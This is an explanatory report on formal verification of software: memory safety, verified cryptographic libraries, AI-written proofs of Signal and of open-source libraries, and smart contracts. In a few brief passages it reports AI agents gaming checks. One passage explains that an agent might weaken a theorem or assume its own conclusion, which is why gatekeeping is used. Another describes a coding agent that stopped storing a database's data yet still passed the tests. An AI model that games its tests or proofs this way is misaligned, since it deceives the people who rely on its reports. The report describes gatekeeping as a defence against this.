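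A program translated into a memory-safe language can protect computers that people already own, while CHERI requires new ones. Equipment that stays in service for decades would get CHERI's protection last. CHERI also does less for systems that must keep running, because a memory error in old C code still causes a crash.

Rust and CHERI work together, because CHERI's bounds limit the memory that a faulty pointer in an unsafe block of Rust can access. A manufacturer designing a new device could write new components in Rust and recompile its old C libraries for CHERI. This is becoming realistic for microcontrollers, but CHERI processors for phones and servers remain at the research stage.

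## Verified cryptographic code and network protocols

Memory-safe languages and CHERI processors stop invalid memory accesses, but they don't ensure that an encryption routine computes the right result or that its running time doesn't reveal a key. Researchers began proving these properties early because cryptographic code suits formal verification unusually well. A hash function such as SHA-256, which reduces data of any length to a short fingerprint, can be written in a few hundred lines of C. Its definition has not changed since 2002, and the standard gives exact formulas for what the program should compute. Most software also gets its cryptography from a few libraries, so one proof can benefit billions of devices.

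Testing is also a weak check on cryptographic code. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that shipped code rarely looks like the algorithm in a standard, because engineers rework it for speed. A mistake in that rework may affect very few inputs. If a missing carry spoils one multiplication in 2<sup>64</sup>, testing a million random inputs a second would take about 585,000 years on average to find it. In 2017, OpenSSL disclosed two carry errors in its code for squaring large numbers.

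### Design, code and timing

A claim that some cryptography is "verified" can refer to its design, its code or its timing.

A proof about the design shows that an attacker cannot read or forge messages if the participants follow the protocol as written. It does not involve code, and the design it covers may leave out something that matters in practice, as the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi showed. A proof about the code shows functional correctness, meaning that the code does what the standard specifies.

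Correct code can still leak secrets through timing. Suppose each message carries a 16-byte tag that only someone with the key can compute. The receiver computes the right tag and compares it with the one that arrived. Here are two ways to do that:

```c
int equal_early(const uint8_t a[16], const uint8_t b[16]) {
  for (int i = 0; i < 16; i++)
    if (a[i] != b[i]) return 0;
  return 1;
}

int equal_steady(const uint8_t a[16], const uint8_t b[16]) {
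  uint8_t diff = 0;
  for (int i = 0; i < 16; i++)
    diff |= a[i] ^ b[i];
  return diff == 0;
}
```

Both functions return 1 exactly when all 16 bytes match, so both meet the same specification. But `equal_early` stops at the first wrong byte, so it runs slightly longer for each correct byte at the start. An attacker who can measure the difference can forge a tag one byte at a time, using at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, plus repeats to average out noise, instead of up to 2<sup>128</sup>. `equal_steady` does the same work whatever the bytes are.

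To rule out such leaks, researchers use the confidentiality condition obs(P(p, s)) = obs(P(p, s′)), where obs is the sequence of instructions the processor executes and the memory addresses it accesses. Code that meets this condition is called constant-time. The condition doesn't rule out leaks from a processor multiplying some numbers faster than others, unless obs also includes those timing differences.

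Compilers can introduce timing leaks that the source code was written to avoid. ML-KEM is a US standard for agreeing on keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. In 2024, Antoon Purnal of the company PQShield found that the Clang compiler had turned branch-free C in ML-KEM's reference code into machine code that branched on a secret bit. He used the resulting timing leak to recover a private key in about ten minutes.

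Some projects prove all three claims together. Almeida, Arranz Olmos and colleagues (2024) proved that ML-KEM's design is secure under a mathematical assumption, that two implementations compute it correctly, and that both are constant-time. They wrote the implementations in Jasmin, a language that is close to assembly and has a verified compiler.

### Three ways to produce verified code

Researchers at Inria, Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University built HACL*, a library written in F*. In this language, a function's type can include its specification, and an automatic solver helps check that the code meets it. HACL* gives secret numbers a type that cannot be used for branching, array indexing or division, so writing `equal_early` with secret bytes would cause a type error. Once the code passes, a tool translates it into C that other projects can compile. Where C is too slow, the team writes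 assembly in the Vale language and proves it correct against a model of the processor.

Fiat-Crypto, from MIT, generates code instead. Curve25519, a widely used method for agreeing on keys, needs arithmetic modulo the prime p = 2<sup>255</sup> − 19. These numbers don't fit in a 64-bit register, so software typically splits each one into five pieces of about 51 bits:

x = x₀ + 2<sup>51</sup>x₁ + 2<sup>102</sup>x₂ + 2<sup>153</sup>x₃ + 2<sup>204</sup>x₄.

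When a product exceeds 2<sup>255</sup>, the code multiplies the part above the low 255 bits by 19 and adds the result to those low bits. This works because 2<sup>255</sup> and 19 are equal modulo the prime 2<sup>255</sup> − 19. Programmers used to write this code by hand for each prime and each type of processor, and errors usually occurred in the carries between the pieces of a large number. The MIT team wrote a general program in the proof assistant Rocq and proved that its output is correct for any suitable prime. The program calculates the largest value each intermediate result can reach, checks that none overflows, and outputs the C code.

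Amazon's s2n-bignum library is written in assembly that engineers have optimized for particular processors. Its proofs, written in the proof assistant HOL Light, apply to the bytes of the machine code and show that whenever a routine starts with valid inputs in the right registers and memory, it finishes with the correct result. This removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. It also lets engineers try risky optimizations, because the proof will fail if they make a mistake. Amazon reported that the verified routines made RSA signatures 33% to 94% faster on its own Arm servers, depending on key size.

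| Project | What the proof covers | Where the code runs |
|---|---|---|
| HACL* | F* source, which a tool translates into C | Firefox, Python's standard hash functions, the Linux kernel |
| Fiat-Crypto | The program that generates the C | Chrome, through Google's BoringSSL library |
| s2n-bignum | The machine code | AWS-LC, the library Amazon uses in its cloud services |

Post-quantum algorithms are new enough that companies can verify their implementations before unverified code becomes entrenched. AWS-LC and the open-source library liboqs both use mlkem-native for ML-KEM. The mlkem-native developers proved that its C code has no memory errors and that its Arm assembly is functionally correct. Microsoft writes new algorithms for SymCrypt, the library behind Windows and Azure, in safe Rust and verifies them in Lean. Reinhardt, on the news site Devtake, reports that in May 2026 Apple published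 proofs for its implementations of ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA, which are part of a library on 2.5 billion active devices.

Most of these libraries also contain unverified code. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* notes that Amazon states which portions of its projects are verified and rechecks the proofs after every code change. The distinction matters to users because Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports vulnerabilities in libraries known for their verification.

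### Why few people used miTLS

A protocol is harder to verify than a single algorithm because it has to handle messages that arrive late, twice, out of order or from an attacker. TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, also supports many combinations of versions and options. The miTLS team, from Microsoft Research and Inria, wrote an implementation of TLS and proved security properties of its code. While studying how TLS sessions relate to one another, the team found the "triple handshake" attack of 2014, in which a malicious server could impersonate a connecting client to another server. The flaw was in the TLS design, so implementations that followed the standard were exposed, and finding it also helped people who never ran miTLS.

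HACL* came out of Project Everest, which also developed the later version of miTLS. The size of the piece to be replaced probably helps explain why Firefox adopted HACL* code while most of the world stayed with unverified TLS libraries. Mozilla could swap one Curve25519 function for another with the same inputs and outputs, without changing any other part of the browser. Anyone replacing OpenSSL also has to replace its certificate handling, its support for old versions, and an interface that thousands of programs call directly. The quality of the proofs can't explain the difference, since many of the same people worked on both HACL* and miTLS.

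The first miTLS was written in F#, which needs Microsoft's .NET runtime, so it was a poor fit for servers and browsers written in C. The later version could be compiled to C, and Microsoft's library for the network protocol QUIC temporarily offered it as an option. TLS also kept changing, and version 1.3, finished in 2018, redesigned the opening exchange. The team had to redo much of the proof, while established libraries simply added the new version.

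### How AlphaProof Code verified part of Signal

Proving properties of code that people already use avoids this adoption problem. The Signal protocol protects messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) presented AI-written proofs about the unmodified code of libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation.

Researchers at Google DeepMind began with the specification, guiding an AI agent as it turned Signal's security goals into precise statements in Lean. Human experts reviewed every statement.

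The proofs also needed a model of the processor, so the team wrote one for Arm's AArch64 architecture that describes how each instruction changes registers and memory. They then compiled the Rust code with the standard compiler and reasoned about the resulting machine code. As with s2n-bignum, a compiler error that broke one of the proved properties would have made the proof fail.

A team of prover agents running on Google's Gemini Carbon model wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026) reports that five people completed the work in four weeks, with none of the proof written by hand.

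In the last part, gatekeeping, AlphaProof Code accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the specification that people approved. Otherwise, an agent might finish by weakening a theorem until it is easy to prove, or by adding the desired conclusion as an axiom. The agents also audited the finished work. They picked out 1% of the codebase for people to examine, according to DeepMind's account, quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026).

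Nobody has to read the six million lines of proof if the kernel that checks them is sound. People do have to trust about 26,000 lines, roughly 18,000 of specifications and definitions and 8,000 describing the processor. That is a lot to review, though it is only one line for every 250 lines of proof. The kernel's soundness matters more when AI writes the proofs, because an agent that tries millions of steps might stumble on a bug like the one that let Lean accept a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

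Twenty person-weeks is far less than the 20 or so person-years the seL4 team needed earlier, although that figure includes the time the team spent building many of its own tools. The AI figure excludes the cost of computing, and *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that Google told Wired the method is computationally demanding.

### What the Signal proofs establish

The proofs cover two parts of a one-to-one chat. The PQXDH handshake sets up the first shared key, using both a conventional method and a post-quantum one. The Triple Ratchet then moves to a new key for every message. It combines Signal's older Double Ratchet with a post-quantum part called SPQR.

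In the model, the attacker controls the network and Signal's servers, and can steal long-term keys or everything stored on one party's device. Forward secrecy means earlier messages stay unreadable after such a theft. Post-compromise security means later messages become safe again, as long as the attacker doesn't interfere with the next key update. The team also proved that the handshake keeps its key secret and authenticates the two parties.

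These results come from two kinds of proof. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption is perfect, so an attacker who sees enc(m, k) learns m if she has k and learns nothing otherwise. This assumption makes it easier to find mistakes in a protocol's logic, such as a message that an attacker can replay. A computational proof treats messages as strings of bits and bounds the chance that an attacker succeeds using any efficient algorithm.

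| | Symbolic proofs | Computational proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography in the model | Perfect | Secure only under stated assumptions |
| Quantum attackers | Covered for the secrecy of the handshake | Not covered |
| What the result leaves open | How well the actual bytes hide a message | Whether SPQR adds the post-quantum recovery it was designed for |

The computational proof for SPQR shows only that the Triple Ratchet is no weaker than the Double Ratchet. It does not establish that libsignal conversations recover from a compromise when the attacker has a quantum computer.

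The team tested whether the specifications were strong enough to rule out real flaws by putting two long-fixed libsignal vulnerabilities back into separate copies of the code. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the system produced machine-checked proofs that each vulnerability violated a symbolic security theorem. These proofs are better evidence than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, which might only mean the agents were not good enough. But two known bugs are a small sample, and the test covered the symbolic specifications rather than the computational ones. The team found no new vulnerabilities in the current code.

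The proofs cover the machine code of a small command-line test program linked with libsignal, not the whole library or a phone app. The apps are compiled separately into different machine code. The team expects the results to carry over if the apps run the protocol code unchanged, but the compiler is then part of the trusted computing base again. The proofs also leave out group chats, timing leaks, people with several devices, and the code that generates keys. If the key-generation code produced predictable keys, an attacker could read messages even though the theorems hold. The proofs also assume that each person already has the other's genuine identity key, so they don't cover someone who is tricked into chatting with an impostor.

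The proofs also assume that the basic cryptographic functions behave as specified, but do not show that libsignal's versions do. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) used AI to prove the correctness of curve25519-dalek, a Rust library whose code lineage Signal relies on. An earlier verification of the library had taken three people five months. Combining the two results would require showing that the properties proved for the library are exactly those the first proofs assume.

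Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. DeepMind went further in its announcement, claiming that nobody had previously formally verified an implementation of any widely deployed protocol. miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS, is a counterexample to this broader claim, since far more software uses TLS than Signal's protocol. The narrower claim still holds because miTLS was new code that few people ran.

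DeepMind has published the proofs, so outsiders can rerun the checks, though reviewing the specifications will take longer. In a separate project called Signal Shot, Signal is working with the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO (2026), which develops Lean, to verify its protocol and Rust code in Lean.

### The assumption that some problems are hard

Even a complete proof of Signal's code would depend on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. A computational proof typically shows how to turn any successful attack on the protocol into a method for solving such a problem. Its conclusion often has this form:

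Adv<sub>protocol</sub>(A) ≤ N × Adv<sub>problem</sub>(B) + δ.

Here Adv<sub>protocol</sub>(A) measures how much better attacker A does than guessing. B is an algorithm built from A that tries to solve the hard problem, N grows with the number of conversations, and δ is negligibly small. If no practical algorithm solves the problem, no practical attacker breaks the protocol. Cryptographers have no proof that the problem is hard, but they believe it is because many capable people have tried and failed to solve it.

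ML-KEM relies on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In simplified form, an attacker sees a table of numbers A and a list b, where

b = As + e (mod 3329),

and has to find the secret list s. Without e, this would be a set of linear equations that a computer could solve almost instantly. The small random errors in e make it hard as far as anyone knows. ML-KEM also builds A from a repeating pattern to keep keys short, and cryptographers have long worried that an attacker could exploit this structure.

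On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results found by an internal Claude model. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, December 2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack, while the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, so its running time grows far more slowly than exponentially with problem size.

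The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve, but advised organizations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. NIST, the US standards agency, said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards.

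If a later version of the attack broke ML-KEM, the proofs about ML-KEM's code would remain correct. Amazon's, Apple's and Microsoft's libraries would still compute exactly what the standard specifies, but an attacker with a large enough quantum computer could read the messages. Anthropic's proofs are also machine-checked in Lean, so the same software can verify both the Signal proofs and an attack on the underlying mathematics.

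Designers can reduce this risk by relying on more than one mathematical problem. PQXDH mixes the results of its conventional and post-quantum exchanges into a single key, so someone who records the traffic has to break both to read it. Conventional methods face threats too. In the same week as the lattice results, US officials urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography because of separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, although they saw no immediate and widespread threat (*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, The Record, December 2026).

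## AI-written proofs about existing programs

Unlike most cryptographic code, most software that handles hostile data has no published standard to prove it against, and its developers never planned for proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) nevertheless reports that its model Claude has proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did this work with the company Theorem.

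### Why an untrusted model can write proofs

Language models sometimes produce convincing nonsense, but this does little harm when they write proofs. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the proof checker rejects an invalid proof however plausible it looks, and the model has to try again.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) asked two leading models of late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, to prove that swapping two capabilities leaves no dangling pointers in the seL4 kernel. The human proof has three steps. One AI attempt left seven goals unproved, and another relied on a rule that doesn't exist. The proof assistant Isabelle rejected both, so neither mistake could do any damage.

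The checker's error messages also help the model improve its next attempt. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a 2025 trial in which an expert had Claude formalize an old research paper in Lean. Claude would write a proof, run Lean, read the errors and correct them, often several times. The expert still thought the project took longer than it would have by hand. On rare occasions Claude misunderstood a concept, wrote a faulty definition that Lean accepted, and built further work on it. Definitions made up over 60% of the code.

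A proof checker can establish only that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms. Tolmach and Klaus, two engineers at Runtime Verification, explain in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that it cannot determine whether the definitions describe the real program or whether the theorem states the property people want.

AI-written descriptions of programs are often inaccurate. ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, keeps votes in a table where a server's new vote replaces its old one. One AI-written description of ZooKeeper kept the votes in a set instead, so old votes remained. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark on which descriptions by leading AI models scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

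A formal theorem can also misstate the claim it is meant to express. In another of their examples, the researchers gave an AI tool the deliberately false claim that if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51 (the correct value is 45). The tool wrote a theorem in which x had to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, so the theorem was provable even though the original claim was false.

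Developers who prove something about a model of a program can also prove that the program matches the model. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about a model of a blockchain's balance checks, followed by a proof that the actual C++ function is equivalent to the model. Anthropic and Theorem did not need a separate model of each program because they reasoned directly about its machine code, as Chaudhuri and colleagues later did for Signal.

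### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Anthropic and Theorem also needed specifications for 123 libraries, and they took these from existing fuzz tests. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each project in OSS-Fuzz supplies small test functions, or entry points, that pass generated data to the library. A test for an imaginary parser of JSON, a common text format for data, might look like this:

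```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  json *a = json_parse(data, size);
  if (a == NULL) return 0;                 /* not valid JSON */
  char *text = json_print(a);
  json *b = json_parse((uint8_t *)text, strlen(text));
  assert(b != NULL && json_equal(a, b));
  json_free(a); json_free(b); free(text);
  return 0;
}
```

The assertion requires that printing a value and parsing the result gives back the same value. A fuzzer checks this for the inputs it generates, whereas the corresponding theorem covers every input up to a size limit. If B is the compiled program, it states that

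for every input x smaller than 64 MB, run(B, x) exits normally.

Exiting normally means the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The theorem has to exclude memory errors explicitly, because an overflow that stays within the program's own memory may not crash it. More than 2<sup>500,000,000</sup> inputs are below the limit.

The work on each test went roughly as follows:

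1. **Compile.** The test and the library become a single program for RISC-V, a processor architecture with a simple instruction set.
2. **State the theorem.** Software converts the test into a specification in the proof assistant Rocq.
3. **Define `run`.** A mathematical model describes what each RISC-V instruction does to registers and memory, and how Linux responds to the program's requests. The program gets a fixed amount of memory.
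4. **Prove.** Claude writes a proof, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
5. **Patch.** If the proof fails because of a bug, Claude fixes the code and tries again.

Suppose the imaginary parser calls itself at each opening bracket, and each call uses 48 bytes of the stack. About 175,000 nested brackets would exhaust an 8 MB stack, the usual size on Linux, and crash the program. A fuzzer that tries only short inputs would never trigger this crash, but the theorem covers inputs with millions of brackets, so Claude could not prove it for this code. If Claude limited nesting to 1,000 brackets, the proof could use that limit as an invariant. The calls would then use at most 48,000 bytes, which would remove this obstacle to the proof.

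The rest of the proof follows the machine code. Whenever an instruction writes to an address held in a register, the proof has to show that the program is allowed to write there. Each loop needs an invariant, like the one for `copy`.

### What Anthropic and Theorem proved

The finished proofs cover 239 entry points and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that they total about 180 million lines, some 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. A program with 18,000 instructions needed around 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Length is a poor guide to difficulty, since AI-written proofs may be much wordier than human ones.

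Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. These fixes may be the most immediately useful result, because a source-code fix helps users of every type of processor.

A fuzz test calls only some of a library's functions, with certain settings, and the theorem covers only those. It also proves only that the code won't crash. A parser that rejected every file would never crash, so the theorem could still hold after a patch that makes the parser reject valid files. Somebody still has to test and review Claude's patches. Where a proof depends on a patch, users get the guarantee only if the maintainers accept the patch and the users install it.

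The model also leaves out several features of ordinary computers:

- **Threads.** It allows only one thread, so the proofs don't cover data races. This limit isn't fundamental. Other researchers have proved properties of the machine code of xv6, a small teaching operating system, on a model with eight processor cores and every possible interleaving of their instructions.
- **Linking.** It covers static programs, which contain all their library code. Most programs load shared libraries when they start, so what they execute depends on which versions are installed.
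- **Hardware.** It assumes that the processor follows the RISC-V rules exactly. Most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors, for which compilers produce different machine code.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) welcomes proofs about machine code because they remove the compiler from the trusted computing base, but he stresses that people still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux. He wants developers to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". This matters more now that AI can produce such proofs in bulk. When a proof took researchers years, readers could assume that the theorem was worthwhile, and other experts would examine it closely.

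Anthropic is publishing the trusted parts of the system, the proofs for programs that needed no changes, and the specifications Claude could not prove. Outsiders can therefore check whether the models of RISC-V and Linux are accurate, and the unproved specifications give other teams hard problems to work on.

Two further experiments involved proving more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude proved the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to the published standard for that compression format. Claude also wrote an interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python, with a proof that it matches a formal description of Python's behavior.

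Python has no official mathematical definition, so the proof couldn't show that its description of Python was right. Anthropic tested the description by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the remaining differences, up to about 850, were all known edge cases. Testing is still necessary because it compares the description with the software people actually use.

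### Zellic's proof for x86

Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Zellic published a proof about a program for x86, the architecture of most PCs and servers. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) believes this is the first proof to cover a complete run of an x86 program with glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Zellic and its partner V12 had started only in mid-September, using AI models guided by human experts.

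| | Anthropic and Theorem | Zellic and V12 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | RISC-V | 64-bit x86 |
| C library | musl, which is small and simple | glibc |
| Proof assistant | Rocq | Lean |
| Main result | Normal exit for every input under 64 MB, for 239 tests | Every run of one program that reaches its `main` function ends in a specified way |
| Threads and linking | One thread, static | One thread, static |

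The x86 instruction set is much more complicated than RISC-V, so modeling the processor takes more work. The glibc library adds further difficulty because it sets up memory and chooses versions of common functions to suit the processor before a C program's own code starts in `main`. A simple program with glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before `main` as it would with musl on RISC-V.

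Even `strcmp`, the function that compares two pieces of text, is much harder to reason about in glibc than in musl. The musl version compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions, four of which are branches. The glibc version has 316 instructions, with 45 jumps and 12 places where it can return, and it uses instructions that process many bytes at once. Zellic had to verify it even for a trivial program, because glibc calls it during startup.

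The proof assumes that the processor matches the one in Zellic's test machine. On a different processor, glibc might use another version of `strcmp`, which the proof does not cover. It also assumes that requests to Linux for memory never fail, that nobody has changed glibc's tuning settings, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The theorem allows the program to crash or get stuck during startup, although it limits what the program can output in that case.

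Zellic's result is therefore a demonstration on one program, while Anthropic and Theorem's covers many real libraries on a less common processor. Protecting ordinary servers would require combining the two and extending them to shared libraries. Proofs about other programs can reuse the model of x86 and the proofs about glibc, which were some of the hardest work.

### How often AI provers succeed

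Test results on seL4 show how quickly AI provers have improved. In each test, researchers hide the proof of a theorem that people have already stated and proved, and ask a model to write one.

| Task | System | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easier seL4 theorems, with proofs of one to five steps | GPT-4 | 20% |
| 1,077 theorems from all of seL4 | Small models trained on seL4 proofs | 8% |
| 660 theorems from seL4's most important files | Best earlier attempt | 27.06% |
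| The same 660 theorems | A small model trained to explain each proof step | 51.67% |
| seL4 theorems from the same collection as the 1,077 | The search method of He and colleagues | Up to 77.6% |

The 660 theorems and the collection He and colleagues used are different samples from seL4, so the rise from 51.67% to 77.6% does not measure how much better their method is. The rise from 8% to 77.6% is a fairer comparison because both tests drew on the same collection.

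He and colleagues built a system around a small model trained to suggest the next step of a proof. Isabelle tries each suggestion and returns what is left to prove. Other tools search for counterexamples, so the system can abandon lines of reasoning that lead to false statements. The system then continues from the most promising state. If it gets stuck, it passes the remaining goals to Sledgehammer, an automatic tool in Isabelle that looks for useful theorems in the library. When people used the system as an assistant, it reduced the amount of proof experts had to write by 79.8% on average.

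These scores probably overstate how much of a new verification project AI could do. seL4's engineers had already chosen the theorems, invented the invariants and broken the argument into thousands of manageable pieces. The models also trained on proofs from other parts of the same project. A system that proves 77.6% of the theorems leaves gaps in almost every chain of reasoning. Anthropic and Theorem's task was harder in this respect, because an entry point counted only when its proof was complete.

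Another benchmark has more than 12,000 specifications and requires models to write both a program and its proof. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass most proof steps to an automatic solver, whereas Lean usually requires the model to write more of them itself. The tasks also differed between languages, so the gap does not show how much harder Lean is.

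The benchmark's results cannot be compared with those from seL4 either, because a model that writes its own program can choose one that is easy to prove correct, while the seL4 theorems concern a design that people had already fixed. Models have improved a great deal since the benchmark, which dates from 2025, but even a high score on short, separate tasks is weak evidence of how a model would do on a library with thousands of functions that depend on each other.

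### The Lean port of zlib

Early in 2026, a team at the Lean FRO used a general-purpose AI, with no special training in proof, to write a new version of zlib in Lean. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, names Kim Morrison as the project's leader. Its main theorem says that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original:

decompress(compress(x, level)) = x

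for every compression level and every x under 1 GB, the limit given in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*.

The theorem rules out any error that would corrupt a user's data when it is compressed and then decompressed, but by itself it leaves other errors possible. If `compress` and `decompress` both returned their input unchanged, they would satisfy the equation without saving any space. The theorem also covers only files that this `compress` function produced. Attackers would send `decompress` a malformed file, and users would then depend on Lean's general memory safety and on the runtime code beneath it, where fuzzing found the buffer overflow.

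Developers can give the Lean port a cleaner design that is easier to prove correct, but other programs benefit only if someone replaces the C library they use now. miTLS faced the same obstacle. Claude's proof about the Linux kernel's zlib, by contrast, covers code that people already run, as long as their version matches the one Claude verified.

### Keeping proofs up to date

A proof applies to one version of a program. Suppose a programmer changes `copy` to work backward from the end of the array. The function still satisfies its contract, but the old invariant, that the first i cells match, is false after the first pass. The repaired proof needs a new invariant, that the cells from i to n − 1 match. Proofs about the functions that call `copy` remain valid because they depend only on its contract.

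If the programmer also lets `copy` stop early when it meets a zero, its contract has to change. Every function that relied on a complete copy then needs a new proof, and some of those functions may be wrong. seL4's single-use reply capability took a lot of work to re-verify for a similar reason.

Proofs about machine code are more sensitive to small changes than proofs about source code. A new version of the compiler may use different registers or put functions at different addresses, which can break a proof even if the source code hasn't changed.

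AI reduces the work of repairing proofs much as it reduces the work of writing them. The checker identifies the steps that fail, and an AI agent can work on those steps until the proof passes. If the specification has not changed, people don't need to review it again. Developers need a gatekeeping step, like the one Chaudhuri and colleagues used, to stop an agent from weakening the theorem instead of repairing its proof. Keles reports that Comparator, a tool for validating Lean proofs, is becoming standard.

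A stable specification also gives agents more freedom to change code. Lorica describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the changed code still passed all the tests. A proof that every stored item can be retrieved would have failed. Developers who require such a proof could let an agent try aggressive optimizations and keep only those it can prove correct.

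Urgent updates are harder to handle. If someone reports a serious logic error in a verified library, its maintainers will want to publish a fix immediately. Until an agent repairs the proof, users must choose between the old version, which has a proof and a known flaw, and the new version, which has no current proof. The time needed to repair the proof matters more for a browser that changes every few weeks than for a controller that runs the same software for years. Maintainers also have to pay for repeated AI use, and a one-time effort like Anthropic and Theorem's does not cover that expense.

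### ARIA's case for a large effort

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, wants to find out whether these methods can protect software that society depends on. Its Safeguarded AI program offered £20 million to teams that use AI and formal verification to harden such software, and took applications until July 1, 2026.

Ammann, who directs the program, argues that better bug-finding models help attackers and defenders about equally, but that only defenders lose time getting each fix installed. She therefore wants to rule out whole classes of errors in critical software before attackers can look for them.

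She compares the task to the work programmers around the world did before 2000 to correct software that stored years as two digits. Few systems failed, largely because so many people had prepared. The comparison supports acting early, but the earlier problem was simpler. Everyone knew the deadline and roughly what kind of error to look for, and a company could test the fix by setting its clocks forward. That effort cost an estimated hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide, so £20 million can pay only for trials of the method.

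ARIA planned to run the projects in eight-week sprints so that teams could change their goals as AI improved. An independent red team would attack the results in every sprint, testing the assumptions behind the proofs as well as the code, much as the attacks on the HACMS aircraft did. Possible targets include components that operators could add to the edge of an existing network, widely used software such as browsers and compilers, and proof checkers.

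Ammann acknowledges that AI's progress in finding proofs does not solve the problem of writing good specifications for real systems. ARIA therefore offered to connect its teams with operators of critical infrastructure, who can explain what their systems must never do and what would persuade them to install a verified replacement.

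## Verifying smart contracts

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers. Contracts on Ethereum and similar blockchains run exchanges, lending markets and other financial services. Anyone can read a contract's code and call its functions. The contract holds its customers' money directly, so an attacker who exploits a flaw can take the money immediately. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) point out in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that the theft is often irreversible.

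Developers also can't rely on patching, because nobody can change a contract's code once it is on the blockchain. Some plan ahead by having customers call a proxy, a small contract that forwards each call to a second contract, which the owner can replace. Of the 541 real attacks that Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected in *CyberChainBench*, only 153 involved a proxy. A proxy also adds a risk, because anyone who steals the owner's key can replace the code.

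### From bytecode to invariants

Most developers write contracts in Solidity, whose compiler produces bytecode, the instructions that the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) executes. Every computer in the network must get the same result from the same bytecode, so the EVM is deterministic and processes one transaction at a time. Proofs about contracts therefore don't have to account for the threads and processor differences that complicate proofs about ordinary programs.

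A proof about bytecode needs a mathematical model of the EVM. Nethermind, an Ethereum engineering company, wrote one in Lean that passes 22,330 of 22,332 official tests for one version of Ethereum.

The usual theorem is an invariant about the contract's data. The proof works like the one for the loop in `copy`, with calls in place of passes through the loop. The invariant must be true at the start, and every call to a public function must preserve it, whoever makes the call and whatever the inputs. The proof must also cover reentrancy, in which a function calls another contract and that contract calls back before the function has finished. Reentrancy accounts for 9% of the attacks in Huang and colleagues' collection.

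An automatic solver can search for a call that breaks the invariant and, if it finds one, give the developer a concrete example to study. a16z crypto's *Formal verification of Pectra system contracts with Halmos* applies this method to contracts written in assembly that are part of Ethereum itself.

Arguments that a solver can't handle need a proof assistant. In *evm-smith*, leonardoalt describes an AI-written version of WETH, a contract that issues one token for each unit of ether (Ethereum's currency) that people deposit. The AI wrote the contract's 86 bytes of bytecode directly, so users don't have to trust a compiler. A Lean proof shows that the contract stays solvent even with reentrancy.

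### A rounding error in a two-token exchange

Suppose a contract holds x units of token A and y units of token B, and lets people trade one for the other. Its rule is that no trade may reduce the product xy. Someone who wants b units of B must therefore pay a units of A such that

(x + a)(y − b) ≥ xy, which means a ≥ xb / (y − b).

Here is a simplified function for buying B:

```solidity
function buyB(uint b) external {
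    uint a = x * b / (y - b);
    x = x + a;
    y = y - b;
    tokenA.transferFrom(msg.sender, address(this), a);
    tokenB.transfer(msg.sender, b);
}
```

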